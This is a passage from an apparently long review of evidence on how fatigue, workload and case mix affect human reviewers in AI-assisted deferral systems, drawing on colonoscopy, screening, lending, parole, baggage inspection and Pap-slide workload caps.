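Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials at one hospital in Wuhan, with 1,780 patients. The trials tested a detection aid, which alerts the doctor to suspected polyps on the screen, and a monitor, which warns her when she withdraws the camera too fast. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), four Danish centres alternated between two weeks with a detection aid and two weeks without. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's day. The table gives adenoma detection rates.

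| Study and type of AI | Comparison | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, detection aid | Early, late in each half-day | 13.7%, 5.7% | 25.3%, 14.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, speed monitor | Early, late in each half-day | 13.7%, 5.7% | 19.5%, 20.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, both | Early, late in each half-day | 13.7%, 5.7% | 27.8%, 35.4% |
| Lagström and colleagues, detection aid | Before noon, after noon | 46.7%, 46.3% | 57.7%, 61.9% |
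| Huang and colleagues, detection aid | First three procedures, later ones | 39.4%, 40.9% | 49.9%, 39.9% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline, because detection with any form of AI was 23.0% early and 22.1% late. But these figures pool systems with different results. With only the detection aid, detection still fell by more than ten percentage points. The fall wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.08), but this group had only 268 patients, and the odds ratio between early and late was nearly as large as without AI (1.97 against 2.42). The decline disappeared only in the groups with the speed monitor. Doctors may have hurried the withdrawal late in the session, leaving some polyps out of view, where a detection aid couldn't find them.

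The evidence from Wuhan has limits too. The trials randomised patients to AI or no AI but not to early or late sessions, and late sessions had fewer screening patients. The low detection rates also rest on small numbers, since endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in only 15 patients in the late sessions.

Without AI, there was no afternoon decline in either Denmark or Montreal. In Montreal, however, the benefit of the AI aid disappeared after the third procedure. Huang and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, in which doctors stop responding to repeated prompts, but they didn't measure how doctors responded, and these patients weren't part of a randomised comparison.

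In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured misses more directly. In a trial with 1,293 patients at three Chinese centres, experts reviewed the video of every procedure to find polyps the doctor had overlooked. Without AI, doctors missed 31% of polyps between 8 and 10 a.m., 40% between 10 a.m. and noon, 32% between noon and 2 p.m. and 26% between 2 and 4 p.m. With AI, they missed 20%, 13%, 11% and 16%. The AI helped in every period, but unassisted doctors missed the smallest share of polyps in the last one. The reviewers would also have missed any polyps that a hurried doctor failed to bring into view.

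The same trial shows why alert fatigue is plausible. The software marked at least one false polyp in every patient without polyps. The doctors dismissed all of these, but a doctor who has dismissed false alarms all morning may be slower to look when the software marks a real polyp.

### Why these results differ from the laboratory

Differences in false alarm rates explain part of the gap between clinic and laboratory. In many vigilance tasks, false alarms are so rare that a stricter threshold cannot reduce them much, so becoming stricter can look like a failure of attention. Screening readers begin with several false alarms for every cancer they find. When they become stricter, most of the women they stop recalling are healthy, and overall accuracy improves.

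Control over pace probably matters as well. Unlike Mackworth's signals or the scrolling CT scans, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. English readers were 25% faster by the 200th woman, but they could still spend longer on a difficult case.

Readers could also stop when they felt tired. The results for the 150th woman in a session come only from sessions in which the reader chose to continue that far, so they may reflect readers' better days. Comparing sessions of similar length doesn't remove this bias, because readers may choose long sessions when they are alert. Accuracy might still decline among readers who have to finish a fixed quota, even though these records show no decline.

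Expertise explains less. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, which gives them far more practice than volunteers get in a vigilance experiment. But qualified radiologists also did worse on the fracture test after a day's work, so experience doesn't always prevent a decline.

With double reading, a second reader may catch a cancer that the first one misses late in a session. This can't explain why English first readers kept detecting cancers at nearly the same rate, because the analysis counted only the first readers' decisions. Most deferral systems send a case to a single reviewer, so the same small decline in detection would do more harm in those systems.

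## Evidence on which cases are in the queue

When a model reads the clearest mammograms and leaves the rest to a radiologist, she has fewer scans to read, but a larger share of them show cancer, they are harder, and they may come in a different order. Most deferral methods assume that her accuracy on one scan doesn't depend on the others in her list. There is good evidence that it sometimes does, although the most famous study of the subject is weaker than its reputation suggests.

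### Rare positives

Screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas a standard laboratory search task has a target in at least half of the images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

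*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People set a much stricter threshold for reporting a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results.

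A stricter threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. If a share π of the queue is positive, the threshold with the lowest expected cost, measured from the midpoint between the two averages in the signal detection model, is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

A lower π gives a higher threshold. The bank's analyst has a d′ of 2, and refusing an honest applicant costs 0.057 times as much as missing a fraud. When 11% of her alerts are fraudulent, she should set a threshold that catches 92% of frauds and refuses 27% of honest applicants. If the bank flags more applications and the fraudulent share drops to 6%, she should catch 85% of frauds and refuse 17% of honest applicants. The rates the bank measured on the old queue are then wrong, even though she is as skilled as before and has adapted perfectly.

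Real reviewers may adapt less than people in experiments, or in the opposite direction, depending on whether they learn the right answers. The shift in threshold was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every image than in those that gave none. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to include borderline cases in a category that has become rare. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues on spotting cancerous blood cells. When such cells were rare, feedback made both novices and experts stricter about calling a cell cancerous, but without feedback neither group shifted significantly. Fraud analysts and radiologists seldom get immediate feedback, so the effect on them is probably smaller than in the laboratory.

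People also look at fewer objects when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, so some of the extra misses may be targets they never looked at. But an experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

A deferral rule that clears obvious negatives makes positives more common in the reviewer's queue, which may help her catch them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect of low prevalence. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. In mammography, though, deferral may not make cancer common enough to help much. If a model correctly cleared 90% of women, the share with cancer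 among those left for the reviewer would rise from 0.4% to 4%, which is still within the 2% to 5% range of most rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis. Few experiments have covered the range that includes the bank's 11%.

### Runs of similar decisions

Reviewers' decisions may depend on the last few cases they saw as well as on the average mix. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, people who had just decided one way were less likely to decide the same way on the next case, regardless of its merits. This tendency was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced people, when accuracy mattered less to them, and when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time. The researchers favoured the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, which is the belief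 that a streak is unlikely to continue by chance. They couldn't completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a decent application looks poor because it follows an excellent one.

Average figures would hide such errors. Suppose a loan officer who should approve half of all applications approves 45% of those that follow an approval and 55% of those that follow a refusal. Her overall approval rate is still 50%, but about one decision in 20 depends on the previous application.

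This research and the work on rare targets suggest opposite effects on a fraud analyst. After a long run of honest applications, the gambler's fallacy would make her more suspicious of the next one, while working through a queue with little fraud would make her less suspicious. Both effects could occur, since the first depends on the last few decisions and the second on the whole session. If a bank sorted alerts by risk score, the list would have long runs of fraud at the top and of honest applications at the bottom, so an analyst who expects the two to alternate would make more mistakes than with a shuffled list.

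Reversals don't occur everywhere. *Hungry Professors?* (Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues, 2024) analysed 14,658 oral exams at the law school in Lausanne, where administrators assigned students to time slots more or less at random. A professor's grade for one student was, if anything, slightly higher when the previous three students had done well. This link was strong in the raw data but much weaker once the analysis allowed for differences between students, professors, exams and dates. People may be less tempted to break a streak when they grade on a fine scale than when they make yes-or-no decisions.

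### The parole boards

The best-known study of case order is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a snack break and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonment and access to a rehabilitation programme.

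They suggest that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the easier option, which is to refuse. When their analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases was significant. This would suggest that workload rather than elapsed time caused the decline, but the two measures were closely correlated. The result could also arise without fatigue. Refusals took less time, so a judge who had heard many cases in a given time had probably refused most of them. If rulings in the same session tend to be alike, the next one was then more likely to be a refusal too.

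The study's conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argue that it was unrelated, because the order depended on when prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts a reply by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persisted after they accounted for legal representation, but they didn't say whether it was as steep.

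Glöckner objects that a rational judge could produce much the same pattern by not starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. In one simulation, 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones would fit into the last five minutes of a session. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would end in the prisoner's favour. The judge would hear the longer cases after the break, which would create the peak in favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

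The real effect of such planning may have been smaller. Glöckner's percentages imply that the length of each kind of case had a standard deviation of about two minutes, whereas Danziger and colleagues reported about five. With a standard deviation of five minutes and a bell-shaped distribution, roughly 27% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The judge would also need some idea of how long the next case would take. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline vanished unless the simulation both dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original study did, and let successive rulings resemble each other.

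However, mental depletion is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Glöckner cites a replication with 2,142 participants in 23 laboratories that found almost no effect of depletion. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* warns against using the parole study to argue for AI in courts, and the same caution applies to deferral. Even if the decline was real, it wouldn't show that judges became less accurate, because nobody knows which rulings were right.

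Such a pattern arose in the Lausanne exams, where average grades fell over the course of the day, especially after the 22nd student. But the later slots had more Bachelor's students, who get lower grades than Master's students, and the decline disappeared when Bergonzoli and colleagues adjusted for programme and year of study. Grades also didn't recover after a break, but rose slightly before it and fell slightly afterwards. These results are good evidence that professors didn't become harsher. They don't rule out that tired professors graded less accurately, because grades that were too high as often as too low would leave the average unchanged.

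### Reviewers who pick their next case

Radiologists can often choose which scan to read next. Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million diagnoses and found that doctors favoured scans similar to one another and scans they expected to finish quickly, and did so more as they gained experience. Because scans reached the doctors' queues at random, the researchers could estimate how these choices affected reading speed. Departing from the assigned order slowed the doctors down, particularly when they picked the quickest scans first. Health Imaging reports that keeping to the assigned order would have saved 2,494 hours a year.

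Doctors read similar scans faster when the scans happened to arrive together, but when doctors choose the scans themselves, the time spent choosing seems to outweigh this benefit. A deferral system could therefore save time by grouping similar cases for them. However, Chen and colleagues found stronger reversals when consecutive cases were alike, so the faster decisions might be less independent of one another.

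Ibanez and colleagues measured speed, not accuracy, and the best case order for speed may not be the best for accuracy. In the theory section's example, where cases took different amounts of time, a reviewer who was getting tired made more correct decisions by taking the short cases first.

Hospital records are also harder to interpret when radiologists choose the order in which they read scans. If they leave difficult scans until late in a shift, the error rate will rise through the shift even if nobody gets tired. A hospital could reduce this problem by comparing error rates by each scan's assigned place in the queue instead of the order in which it was read. It would still need a new estimate after introducing deferral, because a model that handles the quick scans leaves radiologists fewer of them to read first.

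### Measuring accuracy on one queue and using it on another

These effects are a problem for a designer who measures a reviewer's accuracy before deferral begins. Suppose a bank has 60 clear alerts and 40 uncertain ones. The model is right on 97% of the clear alerts and 70% of the uncertain ones, so it would get 86.2 of the 100 right on its own. An analyst who reviews the whole mixture is right on 95% of the clear alerts and 75% of the uncertain ones, or 87% overall. The bank therefore leaves the clear alerts to the model and defers the uncertain ones to her. The table shows the result for four values of her accuracy on the uncertain alerts.

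| Source of the figure | Accuracy on uncertain alerts | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Her average on the mixed queue | 87% | 93.0 |
| Her record on uncertain alerts in the mixed queue | 75% | 88.2 |
| What happens if an all-uncertain queue tires her | 68% | 85.4 |
| What happens if she adapts well to a queue with more fraud | 80% | 90.2 |

A designer who uses her overall average will expect far too much. Measuring her accuracy on uncertain alerts separately, as the standard rule requires, fixes that mistake. But she achieved 75% with clear alerts in between. If an unbroken run of uncertain ones lowers her accuracy to 68%, the system does worse than the model alone, although the bank followed the standard rule with correct data. If she instead adjusts her threshold to the new mix and reaches 80%, the old figure undervalues her. (Both changes are invented.)

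Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, provide a rare test of whether accuracy measured in one queue holds in another. They asked people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI model's estimate x of the probability that each was true. They use a function V(x), the share of statements people judge correctly when they see the estimate x, and assume that accuracy depends only on x, whatever else is in the queue.

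They first estimated V from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements of all kinds. People judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, but only 62% of those to which the model gave a 50% chance of being true. People did better than the model when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse otherwise. The best policy was therefore to defer the statements in that range to people and let the model decide the rest.

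Then 2,000 new people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies in random order. The table compares four of the policies and leaves out the fifth, which gave people a simplified version of the estimate. For policies under which the model decided some statements, the figures include its decisions.

| Statements people judged | Model's estimate | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
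|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain only | Shown | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Uncertain only | Hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| All | Shown | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| All | Hidden | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The first row is closest to the bank's problem because its prediction is based on applying people's accuracy on a mixed queue to a queue of uncertain statements. The prediction was nearly right. People judged a little under half of the statements under this policy, so a drop of more than about two percentage points in their accuracy would probably have been detectable. Removing the easier statements therefore reduced people's accuracy little or not at all in this experiment.

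But eight statements took only about six minutes, which is long enough to show an immediate reaction to a harder queue but not the fatigue of a full shift. Accuracy didn't clearly decline over all 40 statements either, but those came from a mixture of policies. Participants also saw the correct answer after every statement. The experiment didn't test the effect of load, because the number of statements was the same under each policy.

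A longer queue of uncertain cases may be more tiring. When participants could see the model's estimate, they spent about 40% less time on statements the model rated as certain to be true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. Confident cases may therefore work as short rests. If they were removed from the queue, a limit of, say, 80 cases a day would mean considerably more work. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same number of hours on an all-uncertain queue and on a mixed one, then comparing their accuracy on the same uncertain cases near the end.

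The assumption fails slightly in the last row of the table, where people who judged every statement without seeing the model's estimate did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements on which the model is confident are also slightly easier for people. If so, two cases shown with the same x can differ in difficulty, depending on which cases the system assigns to that number.

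The method does allow for one effect of queue composition. When the system hides its estimates, it shows people what share of the deferred statements are true, and they can adjust to that. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the model can mark statements as true but must defer all others, which makes false statements more common in the queue. Treating human accuracy as fixed gives a predicted accuracy of 61.2% on the deferred statements, while allowing people to adjust gives 65.3%. The experiment did not test this policy, so it doesn't show which prediction is better.

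The assumption is even less secure when the model changes. The experiment used GPT-4o, and Agarwal and colleagues reuse the same V to estimate what would happen with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of statements deferred falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the model decide everything falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. This estimate assumes that people would be right as often on statements where Sol has low confidence as they were on those where GPT-4o did. But statements that remain difficult for a better model may well be harder for people too, or have no clear answer. In a check of 20 statements that Sol seemed to get wrong, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12. If people were about three percentage points less accurate on the deferred statements than V predicts, deferring them would gain nothing.

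## Records from lending, fraud, security and inspection work

Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied credit officers at a large bank that already used a deferral system. In March 2016, the bank received 95,041 requests from businesses to change the terms of their loans. An algorithm decided the 64,950 with fairly straightforward risks, so coverage was 68%. The researchers analysed 26,501 of the others, all decided by the bank's 30 full-time credit officers.

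### Credit officers over a working day

The officers averaged 46 decisions a day and approved 40% of requests. Baer and Schnall estimated how the chance of approval varied by time of day, after adjusting for the loan's risk and the officer. A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m., and the table shows the chances later in the day.

| Time of decision | Decisions | Change in chance of approval (percentage points) |
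|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. to noon | 3,629 | −3.1 |
| Noon to 1 p.m. | 2,771 | −4.0 |
| 1 to 2 p.m. | 2,064 | −4.2 |
| 2 to 3 p.m. | 2,654 | −2.3 |
| 3 to 4 p.m. | 3,231 | +0.2 |
| 4 to 5 p.m. | 3,030 | −0.8 |
| After 5 p.m. | 3,367 | −3.8 |

Officers usually took lunch between 1 and 3 p.m., so the pattern fits fatigue that eases after a break and returns in the evening. Other explanations are less plausible here than in the parole study. A workflow system set the order of the requests, so officers couldn't save long cases for after lunch, and later repayments gave little sign that midday customers were riskier.

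But the analysis used only the time of day, not the number of requests an officer had already decided, and the bank had no record of breaks. The decline could therefore come from workload or from the time of day itself. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* shows why the time of day alone can mislead. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of phone calls at around 8 a.m. and to 21.1% at around midnight. The researchers put little weight on this apparent sign of fatigue because the mix of calls also changes over the day. They found no evidence of decision fatigue when they looked at calls that could equally well have reached a fresher or a more tired nurse.

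The bank could make a similar comparison because its officers started work at different times between 8 and 10 a.m. At 11, some had worked for one hour and others for three. If hours worked caused the decline, the early starters should have been stricter at 11 than those who started later. The bank could then test whether load mattered by comparing officers who had worked the same number of hours but decided different numbers of requests.

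Baer and Schnall estimate that applying the morning's standards all day would have led to 569 more approvals and brought in another $509,023 that month, or about $19 for each decision the officers made. This estimate is less certain than the pattern itself because it assumes that approving a request makes the customer more likely to repay. Customers with approved requests did repay more often than similar customers with rejected ones, but officers may have known things that weren't in the database and approved customers who would have repaid anyway.

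The estimate also leaves out what the bank gives up when it eases a loan's terms. About 230 of the 569 customers repaid even though the bank had turned them down, so easing their terms would have gained the bank nothing. The statistical model also has approval raising every customer's chance of repayment, so by the same calculation, approving every request would have brought in still more. The estimate therefore can't show that the morning's standard was the right one. The officers were stricter at midday, but it isn't clear that they were worse at telling good risks from bad.

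### From lending to fraud alerts

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 386,924 forecasts by financial analysts, which became less accurate as an analyst issued more of them in a day. Busy analysts also relied more on shortcuts such as following other analysts' forecasts. Workloads were not randomly assigned, though, and analysts may issue the most forecasts on days when the news is hardest to interpret.

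Neither study covers fraud analysts, whose accuracy would be harder for a bank to measure than a credit officer's. When a credit officer decides whether to approve new terms on an existing loan, the bank eventually learns whether the customer repaid, whatever the decision. When a fraud analyst refuses an application, the bank may never learn whether the applicant was honest. It is more likely to find out about frauds that she accepts. Ordinary records could therefore show whether she misses more frauds on busy days, but not whether she also refuses more honest customers. Money-laundering alerts have the same problem if the authorities don't tell the bank which of its reports were justified.

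Teams can measure whether overload affects analysts' accuracy by adding cases with known answers to the queue, as airports do with X-ray images of bags. This works better than asking analysts whether they feel overloaded, because people can feel strained without making more mistakes.

### Baggage screeners

Airport software projects pictures of weapons or bombs onto the X-ray images of real bags. The screener finds out at once whether she caught the projected threat, and the airport gets a running record of her hit rate, the share of these threats she catches. The record doesn't include false alarms, because the software can't determine whether a bag without a projected threat was harmless.

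Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used security screening records to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, the study found that the share of threats detected stayed stable when images came slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

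Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, with screeners working in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. One group of 22 could screen for up to 60 minutes, stopping early if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The two groups caught almost the same share of threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. But because screeners vary so much, this result is also consistent with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

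The more informative analysis looked at changes within the long sessions. The table gives the hit rates that the statistical model implies for a typical screener. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and the low and high rates are one standard deviation from the average number of images per minute. (The paper's text prints one coefficient with the wrong sign, so these figures use the odds ratio in its table, which matches the stated findings.)

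| Images per minute | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Average | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| High | 86.9% | 81.4% |

Early in a session, the image rate made no difference to the hit rate. If screeners had simply been rushing, a high image rate should have lowered the hit rate from the start. Time alone also did little harm, since the hit rate did not decline at the low image rate and showed no statistically significant decline at the average one. The pattern looks most like fatigue that builds up with the number of images inspected, which a deferral system could reduce by sending fewer cases.

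Another possible explanation is that haste caused both the high load and the missed threats. The researchers measured load by how many images the screener had cleared per minute, so a screener who hurried while bags were waiting would record a high load. Screeners also got faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as sessions went on. This suggests that they came to need stronger evidence before treating a bag as suspicious, but the researchers couldn't confirm this without false-alarm rates.

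Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, found much smaller effects in a far larger sample of 1,482 screeners and 642,035 projected threats. Sessions lasted up to 25 minutes. Their model implies that, even at a high load, the hit rate fell by less than one percentage point between the early and late parts of a session. But they averaged load over each screener's whole day, which would have averaged out any short rush. Working in a quiet room rather than at the checkpoint raised the hit rate by 1.1 points but didn't slow its decline.

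Other studies found no decline. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners inspect images in an hour-long simulation, some with breaks and some without. Performance held up in both groups, but the breaks reduced distress, so distress was a poor guide to performance.

*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) also reports mixed results from industrial inspection. Inspectors searching for weeds from aircraft got worse over several hours, while people doing a four-hour inspection task at their own pace did not. According to the review, inspectors at work often concentrate for only five to 15 minutes at a time before doing something else. These interruptions may act as short breaks, and a deferral system that supplies a steady stream of cases could remove them.

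### Limits on viewing time

European rules address airport screeners' fatigue with a fixed time limit. As of 2023, according to the Swiss research organisation CASRA (2023), screeners could view X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a time, and then had to take a ten-minute break or do a different task. An airport security expert told Buser and colleagues that the limit probably came from vigilance experiments rather than research on baggage. American screeners worked for 30 minutes at a time when Speed and colleagues planned their study, and the origin of that limit was also unclear.

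Buser and colleagues suggest considering screening sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. Their screeners said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes was ideal. But those screeners could stop when they chose, and requiring them to work for 40 minutes might produce worse results than allowing it.

If fatigue builds up with the number of images, a time limit is a crude remedy. At 5.4 images a minute, a screener sees 108 images in 20 minutes, but at half that rate she would need 40 minutes. A 20-minute limit therefore ends quiet sessions, in which accuracy seems to hold up, as early as busy ones. Screeners could instead get a break after 108 images, but that would give them a reason to hurry, which a time limit doesn't.

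However, a more precise rule would have helped little at this airport. Only 15% of images came during periods of high load, and in the model, removing those periods would have raised the overall hit rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

### The cap on cervical slides

The United States limits both how many Pap tests a laboratory worker can examine and how fast, in another kind of inspection work. The worker, called a cytotechnologist, examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limits to a 1987 newspaper investigation of "Pap mills", laboratories that gave their staff incentives to rush. Before the law changed in 1988, some laboratories paid staff by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

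Under the current federal rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than an eight-hour workday. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may do 50, which is the same rate of one slide every 4.8 minutes. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work, and employers must not use it as a performance target.

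The rule also requires a supervisor to set an individual workload limit for each cytotechnologist, based on the cytotechnologist's performance, and to reassess it at least every six months. This comes closer to tracking how accuracy changes with workload. The evidence for the limit includes a second look at 10% of the cases the cytotechnologist judged negative.

States can set stricter limits. New York currently allows a person to examine up to 80 cervical slides a day, or 96 with a good record of accuracy. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general limit to 100 and removing the exception. Laboratories would still have to set and review personal limits below the maximum.

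### Slides that a machine has read first

In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first device that scans a cervical slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. A cytotechnologist looks at these areas and can report the slide as negative if they seem normal, but she must examine the whole slide if anything looks wrong. The device chooses what she looks at while she works under a workload cap, but it isn't a full deferral system because it never decides a slide alone.

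The regulator first set the limit at 200 slides a day with this device and 170 with a rival product. Laboratories then disagreed about how to count slides that needed both kinds of review. The regulator settled the question in 2010, and an FDA safety notice gives the weights. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected areas, as one if she examines all of it by hand, and as one and a half if she does both. The total can't exceed 100. Federal rules enforce this limit indirectly by requiring laboratories to follow the device maker's instructions.

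If the machine reads every slide first and a share p of them need a full examination, the most slides a person can handle in a day is

$$N=\frac{100}{0.5+p}$$

Under the new limit, one person could review 200 slides if none needed a full examination, 142 if 20% did and only 100 if half did. The limit therefore adjusts to the mix of slides in the queue, unlike a limit based on a simple count. Under the old limit of 200 slides, a laboratory where 20% needed a full examination could have given one person the equivalent of 140 slides under the new count, which has a limit of 100.

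Because a full examination uses up as much of the day's allowance as two quick reviews, the weights give a cytotechnologist under pressure to finish a reason to let a doubtful slide pass. Paxton reports that some people in the field objected to the rule on similar grounds, arguing that it penalises those who find abnormalities.

The weights also assume that a quick review takes half as much effort as a full one, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each quick review at the maximum rate. If a good quick review takes longer than that, people can rush even when the laboratory follows the cap exactly.

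In CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, Paxton concludes that accuracy depends directly on the time spent on each slide, and that faster screening cancels out the extra sensitivity the machines provide. Paxton considers the current maximum workload too high for most cytotechnologists. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist Paxton interviewed, also said that studies had found lower sensitivity at higher volumes, and that most had found productivity gains of 30% to 50% with the machines. If working hours stay the same, gains of that size mean 23% to 33% less time per slide.

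If employers use the time a machine saves to give people more cases, as a hospital might with its radiologists, the benefit to accuracy may disappear. A workload cap that counts each machine-assisted case as less than a full case allows employers to add cases in this way.

To decide where to set the limit, a regulator needs more than agreement that sensitivity falls with volume. According to Moriarty, the original limits had no scientific backing. Birdsong (2012) presented professional societies' request that the government reassess the limits for imaging systems by looking at how workload affects sensitivity. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought that almost any lower limit would help, but that changing the limits would not be enough. When the maker of one system later modified it, the FDA (2016) considered the changes too minor to require new workload studies.

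### A fixed cap or a measured curve

An inspector can check a cap from two numbers, slides examined and hours spent, but even this proves difficult. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector quoted by Paxton, had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had passed 100 slides, but not whether someone who worked a short day had gone too fast. When government inspectors find a breach, the laboratory must have every slide from that day examined again.

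A curve showing how accuracy changes with workload would be harder to check. An inspector would need the right answers for a large sample of cases at several workloads, and new answers whenever the machine changed. A laboratory that estimated its own curve would also benefit from finding that accuracy doesn't fall as workload rises.

Employers can game caps in other ways. Moriarty recounted rumours of employers who told staff to finish 200 machine-assisted slides before going home, however long it took. This would have respected both the daily limit and the hourly pace but left staff tired. A rule forbids using the cap as a target, but Bredt estimated that laboratories set 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists' personal limits at the maximum.

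One reason may be that the required checks reveal little about any one person. Suppose a cytotechnologist examines 80 slides a day for 120 days, nearly all of them negative, and a colleague rechecks 10% of the negatives, or about 960. If the cytotechnologist missed an abnormality in 0.5% of these (an invented rate), the colleague should find about five misses. If her miss rate doubled, the colleague should find about ten. A supervisor who lowered her workload limit after nine or more misses would do so by mistake 6% of the time if her rate hadn't changed, and would fail to notice a doubled rate 38% of the time. The check also wouldn't show whether she would miss fewer abnormalities at a lower workload.

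Planting cases with known answers is more efficient. Suppose a bank's fraud team of ten handles 80 alerts per person each day, and one alert in 50 is a planted fraud. The team would decide 16 planted frauds a day. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 85% to 80% between two workloads requires about 900 planted frauds at each workload, so the bank could do it in less than six months if it assigned the workloads at random. It could measure false alarms the same way by planting honest applications. The results would show how workload affects the team's accuracy but not each analyst's, because each analyst would see only about 180 planted frauds in that time.

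An average curve can hide large differences between people. Under the model in Buser and colleagues' study, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 92% of threats, and a screener one standard deviation below average would catch 77%. That gap is much larger than the decline at high load, so it might be a stronger argument for better selection and training than for a lower cap.

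New York's exception, which gives accurate screeners a higher limit, isn't evidence that some screeners tire sooner than others. Someone can be very accurate at 80 slides and get worse quickly beyond that, while a less accurate colleague stays the same at any workload. A personal cap should therefore depend on how quickly accuracy falls as well as on how high it is. Suppose Ana is 90% accurate with up to 100 alerts, while Ben is 90% accurate with up to 60 and then declines. To keep both at 90%, a common cap would have to be 60 each, or 120 alerts in total, while separate caps would let them handle 160.
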